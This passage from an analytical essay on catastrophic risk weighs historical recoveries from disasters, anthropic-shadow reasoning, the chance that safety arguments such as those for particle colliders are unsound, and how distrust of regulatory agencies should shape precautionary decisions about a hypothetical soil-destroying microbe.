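The middle columns predict the results better than the number of steps does. Institutions did well when they had time to correct themselves, or when several teams could try and only one had to succeed. Perrow's theory allows for this, since a complex task can still be loosely coupled. The false warnings fit this pattern less well, because the officers did not fail despite having little time and no room for error. They had a narrow task, though, which they practised constantly, and a second source of information.

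So the record is weak evidence that institutions will fail in general, but better evidence that they will fail at new, urgent tasks that put whoever acts first at a disadvantage. The fertiliser agency's first closure would be such a task.

Those who presume resilience can cite the vaccines, the tightening of the ozone treaty and the reforms after the false alarms. In each case, people did badly at first and then improved. But the first mistake was survivable, and most of the improvements came through agencies, treaties and companies. Presuming resilience is therefore harder to separate from trusting institutions than its defenders sometimes suggest.

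### Few cases and invisible successes

A handful of cases is too few to estimate reliably how often institutions fail. If a strict judge counted two successes in four, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The record also depends on which cases are counted. Including smallpox would improve it, and including carbon dioxide would worsen it. WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, after an intensive campaign that began in 1967. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990.

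Successful prevention is hard to see because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A 2009 simulation by the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues suggests that without the Montreal Protocol, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars to correct computers that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been exaggerated. Countries that had spent much less also had few problems, which favours the view that the danger was exaggerated, though they may have benefited from software that others had already fixed.

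Nobody measured how complex these tasks were before the results came in. People who know that a task failed notice the interactions that went wrong, so they judge it more complex than a successful task with the same number of interactions. In a fair test, independent judges would score tasks in advance for steps, actors, coupling and practice, and researchers would then wait for the outcomes. They could do this within a few years for ordinary projects, such as dams and computer systems. For global dangers it would take much longer, and the planner has to decide about the licence before then.

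## Whether recovery from past disasters tells us about a global one

People have recovered from thousands of floods, wars and epidemics, so there is far more evidence about recovery than about how institutions handle global dangers. Almost all of that evidence comes from disasters that left most of the world unharmed. Before relying on it, the planner needs to know what each recovery depended on and whether survivors of a worldwide disaster would have it too.

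### Panic, looting and help from neighbours

In an essay written in 1961, the American sociologist Charles Fritz argued that disaster survivors usually form a "community of sufferers" who help one another more than they did before. He had worked on the US government's survey of bombing in the Second World War and, in the 1950s, had taken part in field studies of tornadoes, explosions and air crashes. His view was almost the opposite of what many officials believed before the war, when they expected bombing to cause mass panic.

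Enrico Quarantelli began as a student on the same studies and researched disasters for half a century. His *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008) revisits the first researchers' list of "disaster myths", which hold that people in a disaster panic, loot, wait passively, suffer severe mental illness and desert their jobs. The researchers had found little or no support for any of these in the field. *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* (2003), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, describes people's responses over five decades of research as "overwhelmingly adaptive and positive". It also calls it a myth that disasters are best managed through hierarchies of command. Federal investigators estimated that more than 99% of the people below the floors the aircraft hit in the World Trade Center that day got out alive.

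Panic is rare partly because sociologists define it narrowly. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) notes that the public and specialists both use the word widely. Sociologists usually reserve it for people who flee without any thought for others, so a mother who runs from a fire with her child is terrified but not panicking. Panic has occurred even by a strict definition, as in some of the uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm of March 1945.

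Most of the fieldwork took place in the United States, after disasters that ended within days. In 1957 Fritz and J. H. Mathewson described how people, messages and supplies converge on a stricken town from outside, sometimes in larger amounts than it can handle. Sharing is easier when more supplies are on the way. After slow contamination, residents may quarrel for years over how bad the pollution is, who caused it and who should pay, forming what the sociologist William Freudenburg called "corrosive communities". A microbe that gradually ruined the soil would resemble those cases more than it would a tornado.

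### Japanese cities after the bombing

The best-known statistical evidence of recovery comes from Japan. American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War, destroyed almost half of their buildings and killed about 300,000 people. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) tracks the later growth of 303 Japanese cities, both bombed and unbombed. If the bombing had permanently changed the cities' relative sizes, a city's wartime losses should not have affected its later growth. If cities tended to return to their old ranking, the worst-hit ones should have grown fastest.

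The worst-hit cities did grow fastest. Davis and Weinstein used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the part of each city's wartime decline that the bombs had caused. For every 10 percentage points of growth a city lost between 1940 and 1947, it gained about 10.5 extra points by 1960. After allowing for prewar growth, they found that the typical city had regained about three-quarters of its loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. In a later study of 114 cities, they found that even the industries a city had lost typically came back.

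Hiroshima and Nagasaki also returned to their earlier growth trends, although the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 20.8% of residents in Hiroshima and 8.5% in Nagasaki. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* reports that the pattern of homes and jobs within Hiroshima recovered in five years. The bomb destroyed the centre but not the outskirts, and people had good reason to rebuild where they expected others to.

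These recoveries relied on much that the bombing had not destroyed. About 80% of the cities in the study were virtually untouched. In those with any casualties, the average death rate was only about 1%, so most of the missing residents had left and could come back. Some 6.6 million Japanese also returned from overseas. According to Davis and Weinstein, government reconstruction grants accounted for less than one percentage point of growth in the hardest-hit cities, but their figure covers only spending aimed at particular places and excludes general food aid, much of it American.

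More fundamentally, the result does not carry over to a global disaster because Davis and Weinstein measured how cities fared relative to one another. If the bombs had halved the population of every city in Japan, the cities' relative sizes would have stayed the same, and their method would have detected no damage. They showed that a country can restore its damaged parts, but not that it can recover when every part has been damaged.

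Not every damaged city recovers. *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, an essay on the Tokyo firebombing, cites research finding that western German cities recovered much as Japanese ones did, but eastern German cities did not. New Orleans had about 485,000 residents in 2000 and about 384,000 in 2020, fifteen years after Hurricane Katrina, although it is in one of the richest countries in the world. The city was already shrinking before the storm, so the hurricane explains only part of the loss.

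### The Black Death

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 came closer to leaving no neighbours unaffected. It killed between a third and a half of Europe's population within a few years. By one widely used set of estimates, England's population fell from 4.8 million in 1348 to 2.6 million in 1351. It continued to decline for a century as the plague kept returning, and did not regain its 1348 level until the first half of the seventeenth century.

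The survivors' wages recovered much sooner because labour was scarce. Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold wages at their pre-plague level, but by the middle of the fifteenth century English labourers could buy roughly twice as much with a day's pay. People who presume resilience can fairly cite this, along with the fact that society lost nearly half its members and did not fall apart. Courts still sat, bishops ordained priests, and landlords collected rent.

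But the plague killed people and left their fields, ploughs and barns intact, so each survivor had more land to work with. The fertiliser microbe would instead ruin the land and leave eight billion people to live on what remained. Higher wages after an epidemic are no evidence about that case, and might even mislead the planner.

The same plague had very different results in Egypt, which the historian Stuart Borsch compared with England. Egyptian farming depended on a large network of canals and dykes that needed constant upkeep. The network decayed because there were too few workers and the landholding class had little stake in repairs. Borsch found that Egyptian wages fell while English wages rose. Farmers in an English village could manage with fewer workers, but an irrigation system that is only half maintained may water very little land. Modern food supply is more like Egypt's in this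 respect, because it depends on fertiliser plants, fuel and long-distance shipping.

### After states collapse

In a 2023 study of 324 pre-industrial states, Luke Kemp, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and others found that the risk of a state ending rose for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. A state's people rarely died out with it, though. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp argues that many subjects of empires lived better once the tax collectors had gone, and he notes that skeletons from after the fall of Rome are taller. Migration and a smaller population may explain some of the difference.

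Recovery from past disasters could take centuries. Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants in the second century and a few tens of thousands by the end of the sixth, and it didn't reach a million again until the 1930s. Greeks stopped writing when their palaces fell around 1200 BC. They started again about four centuries later with an alphabet borrowed from the Phoenicians, so their recovery depended on neighbours who had kept the skill.

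Kemp expects a worldwide collapse today to be much worse than the old ones. A Roman peasant knew how to grow his own food, whereas most people now depend on distant strangers for supplies, and governments fighting for survival would have nuclear weapons. Haydn Belfield, who has also worked on extinction risk at Cambridge, examines how collapse relates to existential risk in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). That relationship depends largely on whether a collapse would be permanent, and no past case is evidence of what happens when every society collapses at once.

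In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) treat existential risk as the product of a hazard, a society's vulnerability to it, and its exposure, meaning how far the hazard and the vulnerability come into contact. They count failed institutions and distrust of authorities as vulnerabilities. Because vulnerability differs between societies, a drought that one survives can destroy another, which makes past recoveries an uncertain guide. They also warn against looking only for single, sudden disasters, since several smaller problems could slowly bring about the same outcome, whereas most recorded recoveries had time to finish before the next disaster.

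### What a global disaster would take away

The recoveries relied on different things, and some of these would be more likely than others to survive a global disaster.

| Recovery | Outside help | Intact places or resources | Stored knowledge | Stable climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towns after tornadoes | Plenty | Nearly everything nearby | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese cities after 1945 | American aid | About 80% of cities | Yes | Yes |
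| England after the Black Death | Very little | Farmland, tools and buildings | Mostly | Some cooling |
| Western Europe after Rome | Little | The eastern empire | Partly lost | Colder from the 530s |

Few disasters would strike everyone equally, so some outside help might remain. After a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, for instance, Australia and Argentina might still have working governments and some food to spare.

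Stored knowledge would probably last best, because libraries all over the world hold copies of the same books. But a manual on making steel does not give its reader a steelworker's skill, and files on a server are useless without electricity. The effect on the climate would depend on the kind of disaster. A pandemic would not change it, but soot from burning cities could cool the world for years. None of the recoveries in the table took place during cooling on that scale.

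The fertiliser microbe could leave the books, the buildings and the weather unharmed, but it would destroy the one thing that all these survivors had, soil that could grow food. So a planner who asks only whether people have recovered from equally deadly catastrophes would be comparing the wrong feature. The number of dead may matter less than whether the survivors can still feed themselves.

### Only survivors can look back

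Historians write more about cities that recovered than about peoples who vanished, many of whom left no records, so a collection of famous recoveries proves little. The philosopher Teruji Thomas gives a similar example. Ten centenarians who eat Mediterranean food are no evidence that the diet prolongs life if a researcher chose them for their age. They would be good evidence if the researcher had chosen them when they were young and all ten had then reached a hundred. Davis and Weinstein reduced this problem by including every Japanese city above a certain size, whether or not it recovered, but they could do so only for a country that still kept a census.

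The difficulty is greater with extinction, since nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that scientists who rely on the historical record will systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of past events that we could not discover, because we would not be here if they had occurred.

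They give the example of a supervolcano that has a 1 in 2 chance of erupting in each period, where humanity survives only one eruption in ten. Each period then has a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive and a 45% chance of one that kills everybody. Survivors can look back only on periods of the first two kinds, so they would expect to find eruptions in 1 in 11 of them (5% out of 55%). The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high.

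Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He objects that the argument leaves out the fact that a long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. Suppose people look back on eleven periods and find one eruption. Given that they survived, that record is about four times as probable if the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 as if it is 1 in 11. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as probable at the lower chance. Together, the record and the survival favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as if survival had not depended on the volcano.

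Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth and is safe from its eruptions. She could have found a dead Earth, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow, and she would conclude from humanity's long survival that deadly eruptions are rare. A person on Earth who knows the same history has no reason to conclude otherwise. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post, makes much the same point with a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Once its inhabitants have the historical record, they learn nothing more about the risk from the sky.

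Thomas's case is persuasive, though he admits that it depends on a disputed view of when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Some philosophical theories about how to treat evidence about who one is and when one lives would give a different answer. If he is right, the three billion years of life that Taleb and colleagues cite are stronger evidence about natural dangers than believers in the anthropic shadow would allow. His argument does not help a historian who collects only successful recoveries, because that historian really has chosen cases by their outcome.

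One attempt to avoid the shadow uses the age of the Earth. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom considered cosmic events that would sterilise a whole region of space. If these were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before disaster struck, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such events happen less than once in a billion years. Thomas finds that ordinary reasoning from survival gives a similar limit. At 95% confidence, the average interval between events is at least 2.5 billion years by Tegmark and Bostrom's method and at least 4.5 billion by the ordinary one.

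### How low the natural risk of extinction is

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) applied the same kind of reasoning to humans in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. How long humans have existed reflects all natural dangers together, including any that nobody has discovered, so they did not have to list every danger and estimate each one.

If the risk of extinction is a constant *μ* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long is about one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a higher rate all but impossible. At 1 in 87,000 per year, or roughly 0.1% per century, the chance is about one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. If they count from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years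 ago, the one-in-ten limit drops to 1 in 870,000 per year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked whether the anthropic shadow could spoil the result, by supposing that a species usually needs a very long time before it can study fossils and work out its own age. In their simplest model, where that ability arises in a single step with the same chance every year, this changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The effect is small because, when extinction is frequent, the few species that reach science must have got there unusually fast and so would have a short past, whereas ours is long. The bias is larger in models where science takes several steps or becomes more likely with time, and it is severe if science can hardly ever arrive early. If science requires a fixed time of almost 200,000 years, the limits fail altogether. They find such models implausible, partly because some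 groups of people began making art and advanced tools over 100,000 years before others. Thomas thinks even these corrections were unnecessary, and his own calculation gives the original limits.

Other evidence is consistent with these limits. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and typical mammal extinction rates fall below them. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

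The calculation works only for dangers that have stayed the same or declined throughout human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the standard that gave 1 in 87,000 for natural risks, surviving that long rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 1 in 35. An engineered microbe that nobody has released has no record to count, so the method sets no upper limit on its risk.

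Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably much larger than natural ones, though they call their reasons speculative. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural risk. People can also make natural dangers worse, for example by carrying a local disease around the world by air. A natural disease could pose a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it originally was.

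### Survival, rebuilding and decent government

The evidence from past disasters is strongest for the claim that some people would survive a global one. Humans with stone tools survived ice ages and enormous eruptions, and people now live in far more places. As ÓhÉigeartaigh pointed out, a catastrophe would have to reach almost all of these places to end the species. Even if the world's soils failed, some people might live on fish or on food grown without soil. This is a good reason to doubt that any particular disaster would kill everyone, but it sets no firm limit on the risk from a technology that could spread everywhere, by design or by accident.

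It is less certain that survivors would rebuild a civilisation. After the last ice age, people invented farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, so survivors could probably do it again if the climate and soils allowed. Industry began only once, in Britain, and spread from there, so we can be less confident that survivors would develop it again. They would find plenty of refined metal in the ruins, but people have already mined much of the coal that is easiest to reach.

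If 99% of humanity died, the remaining 80 million people could grow back to eight billion in about 460 years at 1% a year. Before industry, the world's population usually grew by less than 0.1% a year, and at that rate recovery would take more than 4,600 years. Another disaster might strike long before then, when people had few means of defence.

The evidence for recovery is weakest for good institutions. Japan and West Germany became stable democracies after 1945, but foreign armies occupied both countries and supervised their new constitutions. After a global collapse, there might be no outside power to do this. The Black Death weakened serfdom in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe responded to a later labour shortage by tightening it, and some peasants there remained bound to the land until the nineteenth century.

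Cruelty can outlast a disaster as well. During the plague, people in many German towns blamed their Jewish neighbours for the disease and murdered them. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that attacks on Jews in the 1920s were more likely in towns where these massacres had happened, nearly six centuries earlier, even though those towns had long since regained their populations and trade.

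## How doubt about institutions changes the decision

The planner has no reliable figure for how often her agency will fail, but she can work out how much its failures would matter. Suppose the agency reports that the factory has a 1 in a billion chance of ruining the world's soils. Even if that killed all eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be eight lives, far fewer than the fertiliser would save. But the 1 in a billion figure rests on an argument, and the people who made that argument may have got it wrong.

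### When the safety argument may be unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for such mistakes. An expert who calculates the chance of a disaster has really calculated the chance on the condition that her argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full chance is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

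Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agency's argument is unsound, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of the disaster if it is. The first part of the sum is then just under 1 in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the agency's figure.

Nearly all of this total comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the agency refined its calculation and lowered its figure to 1 in a trillion, the total would still be about 1 in 10 million. A second argument for the original figure would lower the total much more. If that argument also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, independently of the first, the chance that both were unsound would be 1 in a million, and the total would fall to about 1 in 900 million. But if a tenth of the mistakes affected both arguments, perhaps because both used the same soil samples, the total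 would fall only to about 1 in 90 million.

Doubt about the agency's estimate of 1 in a billion should raise the estimate, because nearly any other value is higher. If the agency had put the risk at 10%, the same doubt would hardly change it, because a mistake could just as easily have made the danger look too large as too small.

### The numbers that the formula leaves out

The planner has to look outside the formula for both the probability that the argument is unsound and the probability of the disaster if it is.

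For the first, Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers. In one statistical model of biomedical research, that rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers never get retracted. It is a rough guide, because a risk assessment for a factory may receive much more or much less checking than an ordinary paper.

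They also suggest looking separately at the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated from the planet's heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Simple calculation errors are common even when lives are at stake. In hospital studies, about 1–2% of drug administrations involved a wrong dose.

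The second number is harder to estimate, because an argument can be unsound and still have a true conclusion. The planner has to ask what she would think of the danger if she had never seen the agency's argument. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 in their example, compared with 1 in 10,000 in the planner's, and their total is ten times as high. The formula doesn't determine which figure is right. For the microbe, her estimate depends on how seriously she takes the biologists who think it could spread.

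*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the method against the objection that, with two guessed inputs, it is no better than a guess. It argues that probabilities in risk management are often contested and drawn from experts' opinions, and that people have nothing better to use when they cannot avoid a choice. Taking the agency's figure at face value is also a guess, since it sets the chance of a mistake at zero.

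The method would not forbid everything either, because mere possibilities cancel out, as in the reply to Pascal's wager. Ord and colleagues point out that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping a pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it.

Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. In their example, there is then a 90% chance that the risk is 1 in a billion and a 10% chance that it is 1 in a million, which averages about 1 in 10 million. So even a reader who thinks they are probably wrong should raise the reported risk about a hundredfold.

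### Particle colliders

Physicists have had to make safety arguments of this kind. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in 2000, some people feared that the machine, which smashes gold nuclei together, might create a "strangelet", a speck of a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert everything it touched until it had consumed the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to assess the danger, and they reported in 1999 that theory firmly excluded it. They also cited observational evidence that cosmic rays, which are high-speed particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

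Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, describes how Adrian Kent, an outside physicist at Cambridge, checked the physicists' claim that one of their cosmic-ray models left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent found that the model only showed the chance of disaster to be no more than about 1 in 10,000. After he complained, the physicists revised the limit to 1 in 100,000 and removed the word "comfortable". These were upper limits, so the true chance could have been zero. But American regulators often act when a product has a one in a million chance of killing a single person, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of the world ending was not very reassuring.

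Kent also questioned the assumption that collisions between iron nuclei, which are fairly common on the Moon, are similar enough to collisions between gold nuclei. If they are not, the Moon's survival is little evidence that the collider is safe.

A second team, with links to the European laboratory CERN, put the upper limit on the risk of disaster at 2 in a billion for each year of operation and wrongly concluded that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. At that yearly risk, 500 million years of operation would carry a 63% chance of disaster. The team's argument also had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was unsound, far higher than the limit the team had calculated.

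Ord and colleagues' main example of a flaw is that the cosmic-ray argument ignored the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this omission only after the collider had run for five years. The example is weaker than it looked in 2008. If Thomas is right that people can treat their own survival as ordinary evidence, the cosmic-ray argument needed less correction than Ord and colleagues thought. Kent's objections don't depend on whether Thomas is right.

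The physicists who assessed CERN's larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider, came closer to following the formula, because each of their arguments covered some of the ways the previous one could fail. The fear this time was of tiny black holes. Giddings and Mangano argued that any such black holes would quickly evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays, without harm. If that argument also failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

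Ord and colleagues still thought that the collider's operators had more to prove. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths out of the 6.5 billion people then alive. Even if the combined argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster given an unsound argument would have to be below 0.15% to meet that limit. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument. A physicist could reasonably answer that most failed proofs of safety concern things that are in fact safe, and that nobody had a positive reason to expect stable black holes that would swallow the matter around them. The two sides disagree only about the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound, which the formula does not supply.

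This problem remains even when the estimated probability is extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If his argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and the disaster had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in that case, the total probability of disaster would again be about 1 in 10 million.

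### Agencies that judge their own experiments

The chance of a mistake also depends on who makes the argument. Johnson, a legal scholar, claims that an agency should not decide whether the risk from its own experiment is acceptable. He thinks agencies can regulate other people's conduct well, but objects to anyone judging a risk when they have a stake in the outcome. As the judge Richard Posner noted, each of the four physicists on Brookhaven's panel either planned to take part in the collider's experiments or wanted the results for his own work.

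Johnson gives several reasons to expect such people to err on the side of going ahead. They receive most of the benefit of the experiment but bear only a small part of the risk. He compares them to the astronaut Mike Mullane, who stayed on the space shuttle's upper deck to watch the re-entry, although his job in an emergency was to open the escape hatch on the deck below. Mullane accepted a slightly higher risk of death for the view, but the rest of the crew bore the risk too. Agencies also try to survive, and their staff know that raising doubts can end a career. Samuel Goudsmit, who ran Brookhaven's physics department in the 1950s, wrote that he would deny the use of its accelerator to anyone who might harm the cooperative spirit, however good a physicist that person was.

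Scientists can also be overconfident without any selfish motive. In 1999 NASA's Cassini spacecraft flew past the Earth on its way to Saturn, carrying 72 pounds of plutonium. NASA estimated that about 5,000 people would die of cancer if the spacecraft burned up in the atmosphere, while outside critics' estimates ranged from 200,000 to 40 million. NASA put the chance of an accident caused by a software error at 3 in a trillion. Cassini passed safely, but a few weeks later NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used imperial units instead of metric ones. A similar error might not have brought Cassini down, since the orbiter was meant to fly much closer to Mars than Cassini was to the Earth, but it is still hard to believe that anyone could have known the risk to within a few trillionths.

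No disaster happened in either case, so the two cases cannot show how often agencies accept risks they should refuse. They do suggest that errors are biased towards reassurance, because scientists will probably recheck a calculation that makes their experiment look dangerous but may let a reassuring mistake stand. A planner should therefore assume that an argument is more likely to be unsound if it comes from people who want the project, and less likely if hostile experts have tried to refute it. Ord and colleagues recommend arranging such criticism by having one team assess the risk and another try to show that it is real.

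Johnson would also let courts review such decisions on their merits. The Department of Energy now mostly regulates its own laboratories. A court that heard a case against Cassini could ask only whether NASA had considered the risks, not whether it should have accepted them.

### When the agency may not stop an unsafe project

A sound finding of danger protects people only if someone acts on it. The earlier example of option value, in which waiting for a study was better than starting at once, assumed that the planner would cancel the project if the study found it unsafe. Suppose instead that stopping the project depends on an institution, which does so with probability *s*.

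As before, the project yields 1 if it is safe and has a 2% chance of being unsafe, but an unsafe project now causes a loss of 100. Starting at once is worth 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100, or −1.02, so the planner should not do that. Refusing for good is worth 0. If she waits, the benefit falls to 0.9 and a study reveals the truth, so waiting is worth

0.98 × 0.9 − 0.02 × (1 − *s*) × 100 = 0.882 − 2(1 − *s*).

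With a perfect institution, waiting is worth about 0.88 and is clearly the best option. With one that never stops anything, waiting is worth −1.12, which is worse than starting at once. Waiting beats refusing only if *s* is above about 56%. Below that, the planner should refuse, even though she still thinks that the project is 98% likely to be safe and that the study would reveal the truth.

If the loss is only 20, waiting is worth at least 0.48 however bad the institution is, so it is always better than refusing. Starting at once is worth 0.58, and waiting is better than that if *s* is above about 25%. Distrust can therefore change the best choice from "wait and learn" to "start now", because there is no point in a study that nobody will act on. With the larger loss, distrust changes the best choice from "wait and learn" to "do not start".

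| Loss if unsafe | Value of starting now | Waiting beats refusing if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 | 0% (always) |
| 100 | −1.02 | 56% |
| 1,000 | −19.02 | 95.6% |
| 10,000 | −199.02 | 99.6% |

The reliability required of an agency rises quickly with the size of the potential loss. An agency reliable enough to guard against an ordinary disaster may be far less reliable than it needs to be to guard against ruin, even if it is equally competent at both.

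The agency will stop a dangerous project only if the study detects the danger and the agency acts on the finding. If the study detects a real danger 80% of the time, and the agency acts on such a finding 70% of the time, *s* is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, and waiting is barely better than refusing. *s* may also fall while the planner waits. Johnson notes that closing Brookhaven's collider would have wasted billions of dollars already spent and upset many careers. If the fertiliser company builds its factory during the study, the agency will face the same pressure to let the project continue. The planner would do better to make the company wait for the study's results before building.

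Because the agency is new, she may have no idea what *s* is. If she treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, her average estimate is 50%, which is slightly too low for a loss of 100, so she should refuse. If the agency then closed one unsafe factory successfully, the average would rise to 67% and she should wait. With a loss of 1,000, she would need to see 21 successes in a row. If she put the burden of proof on the agency by demanding 95% confidence that *s* was high enough, she would need to see 67. Someone who thinks agencies are usually competent would start from a higher estimate and need less evidence, so when the record is short, the decision can depend on whether she presumes that agencies are fallible.

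The planner could also make the agency matter less. Suppose the company can reduce the chance that the microbe is dangerous from 2% to 0.1% by making the microbe depend on a chemical found only in the factory. With a loss of 100, starting at once would then be worth about 0.90. Waiting would be worth almost exactly the same even with a perfect agency, so she would have hardly any reason to rely on one. The company's claim about the chemical would itself be a safety argument, so the planner would have to ask how likely it was to be unsound.

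Doubt about an agency can also weaken the case for caution, because the agency may cancel safe projects. Its officials may fear blame for an accident more than they value cheap fertiliser. If the loss is 20 and the agency would stop every unsafe project but also more than about a third of the safe ones, starting at once would be better than waiting. The calculation also gives refusal a value of zero, which assumes that somebody can enforce a ban.

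### Dividing effort between layers of defence

A planner who doubts one safeguard can also spend more on others. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) distinguish three layers of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience, which they define more narrowly than usual, keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction. For the microbe, these might be factory seals, teams that find and sterilise contaminated soil, and food stores that could keep some people alive.

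A danger has to get past every layer to cause extinction. If *c* is the chance that it gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience, the chance of extinction is *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*. For example, if *c* is 10%, *g* is 20% and *e* is 5%, then *p* is 0.1%.

Halving any one of the three chances also halves *p*. The planner should therefore compare layers by the cost of halving each chance, rather than by how many percentage points she can remove. Lowering *c* from 10% to 5% halves the risk of extinction, but lowering *g* by the same five points, from 20% to 15%, reduces it by only a quarter.

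She should therefore not automatically put her money into the layer she trusts least. If prevention is weak because the inspectors have never practised, some drills may halve *c* cheaply. If it is weak because nobody can stop the leak, the money would do more good elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid. Once it hits, the damage will almost certainly be global and a response could do little, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

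Doubt about prevention makes the other layers more valuable. If the planner thinks *c* is 1%, halving *e* lowers her estimate of the chance of extinction by 0.005 percentage points. If doubt raises her estimate of *c* to 10%, the same measure lowers the chance of extinction by 0.05 points, so she can justify paying ten times as much for it.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should usually be split among all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to each one run out. Suppose that the first 10 million dollars spent on any layer halves its chance of failure, and the second 10 million cuts the remaining chance by only a quarter. A planner with 30 million dollars would do best to give 10 million to each. Now suppose the agency in charge of prevention might waste its share. If the chance of waste is above 50%, its 10 million removes less than a quarter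 of the risk on average, and she should give that money to response or resilience instead. If the chance is 30%, she should still fund the agency despite her distrust.

The formula is accurate only if *g* and *e* are the chances of failure *after* the earlier layers have failed, which may be much higher than usual. Suppose one government runs all three layers. There is a 90% chance that it is competent, in which case each layer fails 5% of the time. There is a 10% chance that it is incompetent, in which case each layer fails half the time. On average, each layer fails 9.5% of the time, and a planner who multiplied the three averages together would get a risk of 0.09%. The true risk is about 1.3%, nearly 15 times as high, because when one layer fails, the government is probably incompetent and the other layers are likely to fail too.

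This is another case of common-cause failure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions that weaken several layers at once "risk factors", and bad global governance is one of their examples. They do not model how the layers affect one another, and they acknowledge that a measure in one layer can harm another, as when travel restrictions during a pandemic slow research on a treatment. If a planner doubts her own government, the most useful extra layer may be one the government does not run, such as a seed bank abroad or a foreign laboratory that tests the soil for the microbe.

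The formula also counts only extinction as a loss. Preventing the leak would protect everyone, including the billions who would die even if a food store saved the last few thousand people. If the planner also cares about disasters short of extinction, she has a reason to spend more on prevention than the formula suggests, and so to keep trying to improve the agency she doubts.

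## Whether fallible institutions can be trusted with precaution

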